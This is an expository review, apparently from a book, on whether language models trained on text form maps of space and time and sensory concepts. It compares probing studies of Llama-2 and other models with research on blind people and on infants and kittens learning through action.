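In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, Meta's family of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used the base versions, which were trained only to predict text, so the results bear directly on what that training produces.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) used the names of 39,585 places around the world, such as cities, lakes and buildings, whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. It used similar lists for the United States and New York City. For time, it used 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, along with songs, films, books and newspaper headlines. Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude, or the year, from the model's activity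 at the last token of each name.

The scores are R² values, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For places worldwide, the score rose from 0.88 for the smallest Llama-2 model to 0.91 for the largest. It was 0.80 to 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.79 to 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.22 to 0.36 for places in New York City. Probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better than linear ones. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score.

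Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe could score well even if the model contained no map. Suppose the model's activity contains only a yes-or-no feature for each country. Researchers fit the probe to true coordinates, so it can attach France's latitude to the France feature and Peru's to the Peru feature. It would then put every French town in the middle of France and score well, but the geography would come from the probe.

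To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe with one country left out at a time. For each place in the missing country, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Guessing gives a share of 0.5. For the largest model, the share was 0.07 when the probe had seen other places from the same country and 0.16 when it had seen none. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but not in the right spot. They took this as weak evidence that the model itself represents position, and suspected that the probe had memorised how to convert the model's coordinates into ours.

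"Language Models Represent Space and Time" concludes that language models have the "basic ingredients of a world model". It claims to have found only a state representation of where things are and when they happened, not a forward model.

### What simpler methods get from the same names

The spelling of a place name reveals a good deal about its location. A decoder can learn, for example, that names ending in "-ville" are often French or American. About a quarter of the names in the world list also included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Garg gave a decoder only counts of the two- to four-letter strings in each name, and it reached an R² of 0.61 for world places and 0.46 for American ones. The Llama-2 probes close 63 to 77 per cent of the gap between those scores and a perfect score.

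For New York City, the floor was 0.33 (margin of error 0.29 to 0.37), and the models scored no better, at 0.22 to 0.36. Many names in that list contain a borough or a number, and the probes may have picked up only that. Gurnee and Tegmark's own test is consistent with this. When they left a whole borough out of the probes' training data, the error for the largest model was 0.43, not far from guessing.

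In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used static word vectors as a different control. A static word vector is a list of numbers, here 300, that represents a word the same way in every sentence. An algorithm computes it from the words that occur near that word in a large body of text. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and fitted the same kind of probe to Gurnee and Tegmark's data. The probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, although no network had processed the names.

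Llama-2 does better than both Garg's control and Barenholtz's, which measure different things. Garg's spelling floor measures how much the spelling of a place's name reveals about its location, and the letters in "Lyon" reveal little. Barenholtz's control measures how much of the geography is available from word associations, because the vector for "Lyon" summarises what people have written around the word in billions of words of text.

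Part of its lead comes from working out which place a name refers to. An average of the vectors for "San" and "José" can't distinguish the capital of Costa Rica from the city in California. Barenholtz therefore also tried static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which give each place its own vector. The table compares the methods on 5,984 places not used to train the probes.

| What the probe reads | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Correlation within countries (latitude) |
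|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 |
| Vector for the correct Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 |
| Activity of Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 |
| Activity of Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 |

The article vectors match Pythia on R², but their typical error is twice as large. R² is based on squared errors, so a few predictions on the wrong continent can outweigh many small improvements. Llama-2's advantage is clearer in the median error. Half of its predictions fall within 758 km of the true location. The article vectors also had some help, since Barenholtz specified which place each name meant and their training text was Wikipedia, the source of the list of world places.

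### How much is just the country?

Barenholtz also tested a predictor that uses only the name of a place's country and outputs the average position of that country's places. It reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2's scores. Countries are small compared with the world, so almost all the variation in coordinates is between countries. A model can therefore score 0.9 without placing Lyon south of Paris.

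Within countries, the positions predicted by Llama-2's probe correlated only weakly with the true ones, at about 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, where 1 would be perfect. When Barenholtz replaced every prediction with the average prediction for its country, which removes all detail within countries, the latitude score rose from 0.88 to 0.93. The timeline is similarly coarse. Knowing only the century in which someone died gives an R² of almost exactly 1, because the dates span nearly 2,800 years. Within a century, no method ordered people with a correlation above 0.14.

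Predicting locations was much harder when whole continents were left out of the training data than when countries were. With continents left out, predictions from every representation were worse than guessing the average position. When the Americas were missing, half of the longitudes predicted from Llama-2 for American places were off by more than 150 degrees, roughly the difference between London and Sydney.

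These results make the map look cruder than it is. A probe fitted to the whole world mainly has to separate countries, so it may ignore detail inside them. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activity everything that a country label could predict and fitted a new probe to the rest. The correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When Barenholtz also removed what the static vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39, so most of this detail goes beyond the static vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes also scored 0.80 to 0.86 on places within the United States, though some of that may come from state labels, just as the world score comes largely from country labels.

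The continent test may also be too strict. If the model stores positions in its own coordinates, a probe has to learn from examples how to convert them to latitude and longitude, and a conversion learned from the rest of the world may not work in the Americas. A failure there shows that the activity doesn't contain latitude and longitude in a simple, uniform form, but the activity could still contain a map.

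### Why word counts contain geography

Researchers knew before language models that text contains information about where things are. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2009 paper by Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan on the geography in ordinary language, and a 2012 paper in which Louwerse and Nick Benesh found the spatial structure of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. Because Middle-earth is fictional, its layout must have come from the words.

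Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain how this works in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Like Huh and colleagues' argument that text and image networks should agree, their explanation starts from the ratio between how often two words appear near each other and how often they would by chance. The pair's score is roughly the logarithm of this ratio, so it is negative for words that appear together less often than chance would predict. Word-vector algorithms in effect look for a short list of numbers for each word, such that multiplying two words' lists entry by entry and adding the products gives roughly their score.

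The months of the year make a good example. Suppose the score for two months depends only on how far apart they are, with these invented values:

| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |

Two numbers per month are enough to reproduce the whole table. January gets (0.87, 0.5), February (0.5, 0.87), April (−0.5, 0.87) and July (−0.87, −0.5). The score for two months is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. For January and February, that is 0.87 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.87 = 0.87, which matches the table. For January and April it is 0, and for January and July it is about −1. The algorithm received only the scores, but plotting the pairs on graph paper puts the twelve months in a circle in calendar order, like the hours on a clock.

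The first of the two numbers rises and falls once a year like a wave, from 1 in December to −1 in June. The second does the same three months later. Real scores do not follow such a neat pattern, but Karkada and colleagues prove that if they depend only on the gap between months, the vectors consist of waves:

$$w_m = (a_1\cos\theta_m,\; a_1\sin\theta_m,\; a_2\cos 2\theta_m,\; a_2\sin 2\theta_m,\; \dots)$$

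Here θ_m is the month's angle on the clock, at 30 degrees per month, and each a is the strength of a wave. If the scores fall off exponentially with the gap, as they roughly do in Wikipedia, the slow waves are the strongest.

Historical years don't repeat, so their vectors form an open curve instead of a circle. Places vary in two directions, so their vectors form a curved sheet. In both cases, the slowest waves change gradually from one end of the range to the other and give a rough position, while faster waves add detail. A linear probe can take a weighted sum of these waves to recover the year or the coordinates, and so read a map from a model's activity.

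The theory held up fairly well on real text. Karkada and colleagues computed word vectors from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. The months formed a circle, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed the predicted curve, with kinks around the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has an unusual number of articles. For 48 American states, they compared the vectors with a model in which the score of two states depends only on the distance between them. The main patterns were similar, and they also appeared in the activity of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Gurnee and Tegmark needed a probe fitted to the right answers to recover their coordinates, but these shapes appeared without one, in the directions along which the vectors varied most.

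In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of order with almost no fitting. They took text vectors from commercial models by companies such as OpenAI and Google, subtracted the vectors of a few late texts from those of a few early ones, and ranked all the texts along the resulting direction. This put American presidents' State of the Union addresses in roughly chronological order.

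The geometry forms even without sentences that name two months together. Karkada and colleagues reset the score of every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance, and left the other scores alone. With 1,000 numbers per word, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August". In a smaller test, ten seasonal words were enough to put the twelve months in order, while the words "one" to "seventeen" did not help. Similarly, Lima and Cusco could end up close together even if no sentence named them both, because writers mention the Andes near each of them.

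### Does this debunk the map or explain it?

A probe's success on Llama-2 doesn't show that the network did more than learn associations between words, because averages of word vectors get halfway to a perfect score and vectors for the right article get most of the way. Barenholtz concludes that high accuracy by itself cannot distinguish a representation of the world from word associations. Language models may still contain such a representation.

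Karkada and colleagues suggest instead that word associations are how the map gets into the model. People mention places together partly because the places are close, since neighbouring towns share roads, weather, rulers and football leagues. A method that summarises which words appear together will therefore recover some of the layout. This does not make the layout less real, since a surveyor's map is also only a summary of measured angles and distances.

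The debunking reading is right about the original evidence, and the explanatory reading seems right about what the vectors contain. Karkada and colleagues show that some statistics of text have the same geometry as the things the text describes, so Gurnee and Tegmark's choice between "superficial statistics" and representations that reflect the real world is partly a false one. Predicting text does seem to produce a rough map, and this doesn't require a large network.

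Such a map has predictable weaknesses, though. It is less accurate at finer scales, where the waves are weaker, which fits what Barenholtz found within countries. It is also distorted wherever people write about places for reasons other than location. For example, Réunion is an island in the Indian Ocean near Madagascar, but it is part of France and French sources write about it as such. A model that relied on associations alone might put it in Europe. Barenholtz recommends testing models on places like this, whose location differs from what their names and associations suggest.

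The comparison with a child also depends on the scale. Children learn from other people that Peru lies west of Kenya, as a language model does, because no child can see it. But a child can work out the layout of rooms and streets for herself, like the blind toddler who walked straight from one object to another. The evidence for maps in Llama-2 is clear for the world but weakens at smaller scales, and for New York it is no better than the baseline. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the largest model had its biggest relative lead over the smaller ones on New York, so more capable models may have better city maps.

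### Does the model use its map?

Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons in Llama-2 whose activity tracked location or date. When they set one location neuron to zero in the smallest model, the model's predictions got worse mostly for words that depend on geography, such as the climate code in a description of a tropical town. Setting another to zero made the model worse at predicting the word "Europe" in a sentence describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe.

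Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, tested the timeline more directly. Modell fitted a curve through Llama-2-7B's activity for songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, with a point for each year. While the model processed prompts about the release dates of 1,400 works, Modell added the point for a different year to its activity. This made the model more likely to answer with a year close to the new one. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14 of 32 and had vanished by layer 20. It was also much larger for some target years than for others. The model still nearly always answered with a year, except when the added point came from the 1950s. This is good evidence that the model uses its timeline to answer such questions. Modell found a similar structure for places in the United States, including features for individual states, but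 did not run the same experiment on it.

There is less evidence about layouts at the scale of a room. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a version of Llama-3.2 short scenes such as "The cup is above the table." They tested whether the model's activity for "above and to the right" was the sum of its activity for "above" and for "right", as it would be for arrows on a page. The two differed by an average angle of 67 degrees in the full activity, and by 6 degrees after the researchers reduced the activity to its few main directions. Relations such as "above" and "below" also had nearly opposite directions, but again mostly in the reduced space. A space with so few directions leaves little room for a mismatch, so these results are weak evidence for an inner model of space.

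### Learning a layout from local descriptions

Real place names always carry associations, so it is hard to tell whether a model has worked out where a place is or has absorbed what usually appears around its name. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, avoided this problem by inventing a city. They scattered 1,024 places with arbitrary labels over a square 100 km on each side and wrote sentences that gave the distance and bearing from one place to another, but no coordinates. They then continued pretraining Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on these sentences.

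After training on 80 per cent of the pairs, the model predicted the distances for the remaining pairs with an average error of 0.11 per cent. With 40 per cent, the error was 2.63 per cent. A probe could read a place's coordinates from the model's activity to within 1.2 km on average, compared with 39 km before training. The probe had hidden layers and might have computed part of the map itself, but the researchers also compared distances within the activity directly with distances on the map, and they matched closely.

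The model solved this version of the travellers' notes task, but the notes were unusually precise. In principle, one exact distance and bearing from a known place is enough to locate a new one, and ordinary writing seldom gives either. The experiment shows that a language model can combine local statements into a consistent layout when the text supplies them, which makes it more plausible that the rough geography in larger models is a real layout too. It doesn't show how good a layout a model can learn from novels and newspapers.

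Xia and colleagues also tested whether the model could use its layout for something new. They trained it further on descriptions of the fastest routes between places, but left 200 places out of these descriptions. When they asked for routes between those 200 places, the model's directions ended about 10 km from the destination on average. A model given the same route training but not the earlier sentences about distances missed by about 50 km. So the layout carried over to a different task, but only roughly, since neither model got any of the fastest routes exactly right.

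When the 200 places did appear in training, as one end of routes to other places, the model found the exact fastest route between two of them 84 per cent of the time. But it coped badly with detours, much like the taxi networks that had learned from shortest routes. When the researchers took routes it had planned correctly and changed one step to a different road, the model's next step followed an available road only 12 per cent of the time. It recovered better when the detour led through junctions where many training routes had turned.

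## Colour, touch and movement learned from words alone

Distances and bearings are easy to put into words, so a small language model could work out the layout of an invented city from sentences. Colours, textures and movements are harder to describe. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could teach a blind person what colour is. Kim, Elli and Bedny recount in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019) that he supposed a blind person might learn to say that marigolds are yellow but take "yellow" to mean how the petals feel. A text-only model lacks touch as well as sight.

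### What people blind from birth know about seeing

Landau and Gleitman (1984), in *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms to a Blind Child*, followed three blind children from about 18 months to five years of age. After a mild initial delay, the children's speech developed much like that of sighted children. For a blind three-year-old they tested, "look" meant exploring a thing with her hands. When told to look at a table, she kept her head still and ran her hands all over it, while four blindfolded sighted children of the same age turned their covered eyes towards it. When told to touch the table but not look at it, she only banged on it.

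She also knew that other people look in a different way, and by the age of three she had a working model of sight, although she was blind. When asked to let her mother touch an object, she put it in her mother's hand, but when asked to let her mother see it, she usually held it up at a distance. She turned round to show the back of her trousers. When told to make sure her mother couldn't see something, she blocked the view with her body.

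To find out how she learned this, Landau and Gleitman studied 15 hours of video of the girl with her mother. The mother mostly said "look" when an object was within the girl's reach, but the same was true of almost every common verb she used. Grammar was a better way to tell the verbs apart. The mother said things like "Let's see if Granny's home", but never "Let's put if Granny's home". Landau and Gleitman concluded that the girl combined both kinds of evidence. A text-only model gets the grammatical evidence but not the evidence about which objects are within reach.

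Colour is a harder case, because nothing that a blind person can hear or touch resembles it. In 1978, Gloria Marmor gave people 36 cards, each with a pair of colour words such as "green" and "gold", and asked them to rank the pairs by similarity (*Describing a Visual World Without Vision*, The American Scholar). When Marmor plotted the colours so that similar ones lay close together, they formed a circle in roughly the order of the spectrum, both for people blind from birth and for sighted people. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from early in life also judged red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people did.

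### Inferring what animals look like

Kim and colleagues asked 20 adults who were blind from birth and 20 sighted adults to sort cards with the names of 30 animals into piles, by one aspect of the animals' appearance at a time. They measured how closely the two groups' piles matched. They also scored how easily sighted people could put each aspect into words, giving a higher score when people used few words and agreed on them.

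| Aspect | Match between blind and sighted groups (correlation) | How easily sighted people put it into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, which sighted people describe in a word or two. They should have done best on it if they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. For example, anyone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings. This doesn't work for colour, because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

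The mistakes support this explanation. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differed most in shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Half the blind participants thought hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. More blind than sighted people said that sharks have scales (55 per cent against 20), which is correct, though the scales are too fine to see easily.

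Blind people can also infer facts about colour when those facts have a reason behind them. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, describe earlier work in which only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow, but blind and sighted people agreed that two strawberries are more likely to match in colour than two cars. In their own experiment, they asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. Both groups gave a fairy tale book more colours than an instruction manual. One blind participant explained that such books are for children, and "colors grab a kid's attention". Blind people's estimates correlated with how useful other people thought many colours would be for each object (0.82, against 0.84 for sighted people).

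These results refute Locke's claim about marigolds, but they do not show that a learner with no senses at all could do the same. A blind child knows from touch what it is like to perceive something, and can understand sight as a way of perceiving things from further away. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* shows how much touch helps. When asked to act out words silently, blind adults gestured relatively less often than sighted adults for animals and for things too big to handle, but no less for objects that people pick up and use. Blind children also talk with people who answer them. But a large language model receives far more language than any child, so it might learn from text alone what a blind child learns from touch and conversation.

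### Colour in models that learn from text

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, looked for Marmor's circle inside language models. They used BERT and two similar models, which learn by filling gaps in text or spotting words that somebody has swapped, and not by predicting the next token. In earlier work, 51 people had named 330 coloured chips. Abdou and colleagues averaged the chips that people called "red", "turquoise" and so on, which gave each of 18 common names a position in CIELAB, a space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They then turned the distance d between two colours into a similarity:

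$$\text{sim} = e^{-0.001\, d^2}$$

The similarity is 0.90 at a distance of 10 and only 0.08 at 50. Beyond some point, two colours just look different, and moving them further apart hardly lowers the similarity.

The researchers compared these similarities with how similar the models' activity was for the same names. The rank correlation reached 0.26 for BERT, which is weak but above chance. Linear probes could also partly predict a chip's colour from the model's activity for its names. After subtracting the score they got with shuffled colours, the probes explained up to 76 per cent of the variation for BERT and 78 per cent for another model.

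Static word vectors did almost as well, with a rank correlation of 0.23 and 72 per cent of the variation. As with the map of the world in Llama-2, much of the structure is already present in which words occur near each other. For example, "orange" and "red" both appear near "sunset" and "flame". *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) found that static word vectors also predict which adjectives blind and sighted people associate with colours, such as "hot" with red. Vectors computed from fiction predicted these associations best, better even than GPT-4.

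A circle of colours learned from text has the same weakness as the map drawn from the travellers' notes, which might be a mirror image. Nothing in the circle fixes which point on it is red. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested how much help a text-only model needs to connect such a structure to something outside it. They showed models a small grid drawn in text characters, with one square marked and the word "left", and then tested them on "right". They ran the same kind of test with colour names and numerical colour codes. The smaller models did poorly, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, often answered correctly even for words it had seen no example of. If this is typical, text can supply most of the relations between concepts, and a few examples can attach them to the things they describe, though the things in this experiment were only characters and codes.

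Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, tested three GPT models on hearing and taste as well as colour. They described two stimuli, such as two musical notes given by their frequencies, asked the models how similar the two were, and compared the answers with people's. The best model's answers correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and 0.84 for colour, but only 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that makes a violin sound different from a flute. For pitch, two halves of the human data correlated with each other at 0.95, so the best model, GPT-4, did about as well as it could have. It also rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as people do.

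The models could have got some of these answers from music theory or from arithmetic on the colour codes, without any knowledge of how people perceive the notes or colours. Marjieh and colleagues partly addressed this by shifting the frequencies slightly, so that the notes no longer matched any table, and the pitch scores stayed just as high. They also replaced the codes with ordinary colour names, and GPT-4 still reached 0.79.

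The models also reproduced differences between languages. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue. When asked in Russian to name 330 colours, GPT-4 mostly used the light word for 33 of them and the dark word for 18, while Russian speakers mostly used the light word for 26 and the dark word for 29. GPT-3.5, which had learned from text alone, made a similar distinction. But GPT-4 called 46 colours turquoise, while people called only 15 that.

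How closely a model's colour associations match people's also depends on the concept. *Estimating human color-concept associations from multimodal language models* compared GPT-4's ratings of how strongly colours go with each concept to people's ratings, and the correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.93 across concepts. It was highest for concepts that people associate with only a few colours.

### Ratings of 4,442 words

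Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on a much wider range of words, using human ratings from two existing surveys. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on scales such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture they were. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word stands for through each of six senses (including sensations inside the body) and by moving each of five parts of the body. The two surveys share 4,442 words, from "flower" to "justice".

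The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini nearly the same instructions as the people had received. The one change was to ask how far "human beings", rather than "you", experience a thing by smelling it, because the original wording kept producing replies that the model had no body.

GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average of all participants' ratings at 0.93 for how pleasant a word is, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for movements of the hand and arm. Xu and colleagues also tested, for each scale, whether a model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less well.

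| Type of scale | Scales | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional and other non-sensory | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sensory | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bodily movement | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a third comparison, Xu and colleagues combined the scales to check whether the models and people placed the same words close together. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, for example, but pasta is more like noodles once taste and appearance count as well. The OpenAI models matched people almost as well on the sensory scales as on the non-sensory ones, but much less well on movement. The Google models did much worse on the sensory and movement scales than on the non-sensory ones, with no clear difference between the senses and movement. So the gap between non-sensory and bodily scales is well supported, but the evidence that movement is hardest is clear only for OpenAI's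 models.

Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why movement might be hard to learn from text. People may seldom describe it. For example, hardly anyone writes that they bent at the waist to pick a flower. Or people's knowledge of movement may depend on having made the movements themselves, which could be tested with people born without limbs.

Some of the gap may also come from differences between the surveys. All the non-sensory ratings came from people at the University of Glasgow, whose average age was about 22, and all the sensory and movement ratings came from online workers about 13 years older. Xu and colleagues checked the models against other surveys and mostly got similar results, but they chose only scales on which the models already agreed well with people. The check therefore supports the high scores but gives little evidence about the low ones.

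### Did training on images help?

Xu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which they say had learned only from text, with the same companies' newer models, GPT-4 and Gemini, which they say had also learned from images. They used human ratings to calculate how closely each of the 18 scales was related to vision. The scale for how easily people can picture a thing was closely related (0.69), while the taste scale was not (0.01). GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 tended to be larger on scales more closely related to vision, and this relationship explained 70 per cent of the variation in improvement. It explained only 26 per cent for Gemini over PaLM. The models' ratings for touch also improved, perhaps because people can see that velvet is soft.

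This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more ways than its use of images. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat the other models by about as much on pitch and taste as on colour, and thought better training on text was the more likely cause. GPT-4 also judged colours about as well from their names as from pictures of them (0.79 and 0.77). Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a newer text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, which suggests that a model can reach GPT-4's level on these scales without images.

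Researchers disagree about whether GPT-4 was trained only on text. Hauptman and colleagues, who described it as trained exclusively on text, gave a mid-2023 version their task about colourful objects. Like people, it gave more colours to objects that benefit from them, and its estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted individuals. It explained the colours of an instruction manual with an answer that began "Most I've seen", although it had never seen a manual. If Xu and colleagues are right that GPT-4 was not trained on text alone, this experiment doesn't show what text alone can teach.

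Except for DeepSeek-V3, from the end of 2024, the models Xu and colleagues tested are 2023 versions that developers have long since replaced. Repeating the study on the leading models of 2026 would show whether the gap has closed, but not whether text alone closed it. A cleaner test would be to train two models the same way but give images to only one.

### What a rating can and cannot show

Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, gave a similar rating task to 17 people who had been blind since birth or early childhood and 17 sighted people, all Dutch speakers. The participants rated 100 nouns, such as "squirrel", "velvet" and "cigar", on how much people experience each thing through each sense. Much as Xu and colleagues had, Speed and colleagues asked about "people" because they assumed that blind participants would otherwise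 answer zero for vision.

The blind participants' ratings for vision averaged 4.09 out of 5 and the sighted participants' averaged 4.36, a difference that was not significant. So a person can rate the role of sight in other people's lives without being able to see. This weakens one reading of Xu and colleagues' results, that the models did badly on the sensory scales simply because they lack the senses. But blind people have other senses and have spent their lives among people who see, and the two studies used different words and languages.

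Blind participants also gave higher ratings for touch (3.35 against 2.74), although the question was about people in general. Their own experience seems to have influenced their idea of what people experience. Having a body therefore plausibly helps with such ratings, even if it isn't essential.

A good rating doesn't show that a model knows what anything smells like, because a rose and manure could both score 5 for smell. Similarity judgements reveal more, because a model must have some information about how smells or colours relate to each other to get them right. But a person with no sense of smell could learn from books that a rose smells more like a peony than like manure, and still be unable to recognise a rose by smell, as a four-year-old who has played in a garden might. None of these rating tasks tests that ability, and a text-only model can't demonstrate it because it has no way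 to take in a smell.

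## Whether a learner must act on the world

OpenAI's models matched people's ratings least well on bodily movement, perhaps because people know movements partly from making them. Some psychologists make the broader claim that a learner who only watches can find out which things go together, but not which one causes the other. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a language model that associates the words "fire" and "smoke" without any conception that fire causes smoke. The paper, which comes from Gopnik's group, uses a definition from philosophy, roughly that X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y.

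### A lamp, a fan and a diary

Suppose a lamp and a fan stand in a hall and nobody can see the wiring. Every evening, somebody who never touches either of them writes down which are on. After many years, the diary shows these shares of evenings:

| | Fan on | Fan off |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 40% | 10% |
| Lamp off | 10% | 40% |

One explanation is that the lamp controls the fan. The lamp comes on half the evenings on average, and a faulty relay makes the fan match it four times out of five. Another explanation is that the fan controls the lamp in the same unreliable way. Both predict exactly this table. A network trained to predict the diary would reach the same minimum loss, about 1.72 bits per evening, whichever explanation its internal structure resembled, and training on more evenings would not help distinguish the two.

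A child can settle the matter by turning the lamp on herself. The notation do(lamp on) means that somebody sets the lamp from outside, whatever would otherwise have controlled it:

| | Lamp controls fan | Fan controls lamp |
|---|---|---|
| P(fan on, given that the lamp is on) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(fan on, given do(lamp on)) | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If she does this on 20 evenings, the fan should be on about 16 times if the lamp controls it and about 10 times if it doesn't. She also needs to try switching the fan, because a timer in the cellar that controls both could have produced the same diary.

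Observers sometimes have other clues, such as a fan that always starts a second after the lamp comes on. Someone else's actions can also be enough. If the diary included twenty entries like "Ann switched the lamp on to see what would happen, and the fan started", a careful reader could work out the wiring without touching the lamp herself. The example therefore shows that a learner needs information about actions, but not that she must perform them.

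### Kittens, crawlers and sticky mittens

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether kittens must move themselves to learn from what they see. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and its movements pulled the other along, so both saw much the same things. They then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a clear surface with a floor just beneath one side and a drop beneath the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had only ridden showed no sign of being able to.

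*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) also describes a follow-up in which kittens used one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens later passed the test with the walking eye and failed it with the riding eye, so riding had not simply made them inactive.

But other researchers found the carousel result hard to replicate. One team suspected that the riding kittens had paid too little attention. It gave some kittens toy cars to watch, and let others drive a cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. These kittens passed the cliff test without having walked. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020) point out in *Where Is the Action in Perception?* that the kittens could still move their heads and eyes, and so could learn how their own movements changed what they saw. The studies therefore show that kittens can learn to see depth without walking, but not that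 they can learn to see it without moving at all.

Human infants see depth before they can crawl. When an adult lowers a six-month-old towards the shallow side of a visual cliff, the infant stretches out her arms to land, but over the deep side she does not. Yet she isn't afraid of the drop. In *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, Anderson, Campos and colleagues (2013) describe mothers' reports that new crawlers would go straight over the edge of a bed but start to avoid such drops two to four weeks later. Falls don't explain the change, because infants who have fallen are hardly more careful than others.

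Infants who crawl might be warier of heights because they are more mature, so a randomised experiment is more convincing than a comparison of crawlers with non-crawlers. In *The Epigenesis of Wariness of Heights*, researchers randomly chose some infants who could barely crawl, if at all, to drive a small motorised cart. These infants became warier of heights than the others. Anderson and colleagues explain that a baby who steers herself learns to use the flow of surfaces at the edges of her view to keep her balance. At a drop-off much of this flow disappears, which makes her feel unsteady. *Fear of Heights in Infants?* argues that infants avoid drop-offs because they can tell what their own bodies can and cannot do, rather than because they are afraid. On either account, they have learned something about the world in relation to themselves.

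Infants who crawl also tend to be better at searching for hidden objects. Anderson and colleagues describe a study of infants aged eight and a half months who watched somebody hide a toy in one place and then in another. After a three-second delay, 76 per cent of those who had been crawling or using a baby walker for at least nine weeks searched in the right place, compared with 13 per cent of those who could not yet move around. Infants who crawled on their bellies did no better than those who could not crawl, perhaps because the effort left them little attention for their surroundings. Seven infants with spina bifida, who learned to crawl late, searched correctly 14 per cent of the time before they began crawling and 64 per cent of the time afterwards. Nobody had yet tested this link as rigorously as the one between moving around and wariness of heights.

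Experiments on reaching have had mixed results. Amy Needham and colleagues gave three-month-olds mittens covered in Velcro, so that toys stuck when the infants swatted at them. After two weeks of practice for ten minutes a day, these infants reached for toys seven times in four minutes, compared with five times for untrained infants. *The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020) reviewed the 17 studies that followed and found only weak support for an effect on reaching. *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study* (van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues, 2022), whose method was registered in advance, tested 96 infants and found no improvement.

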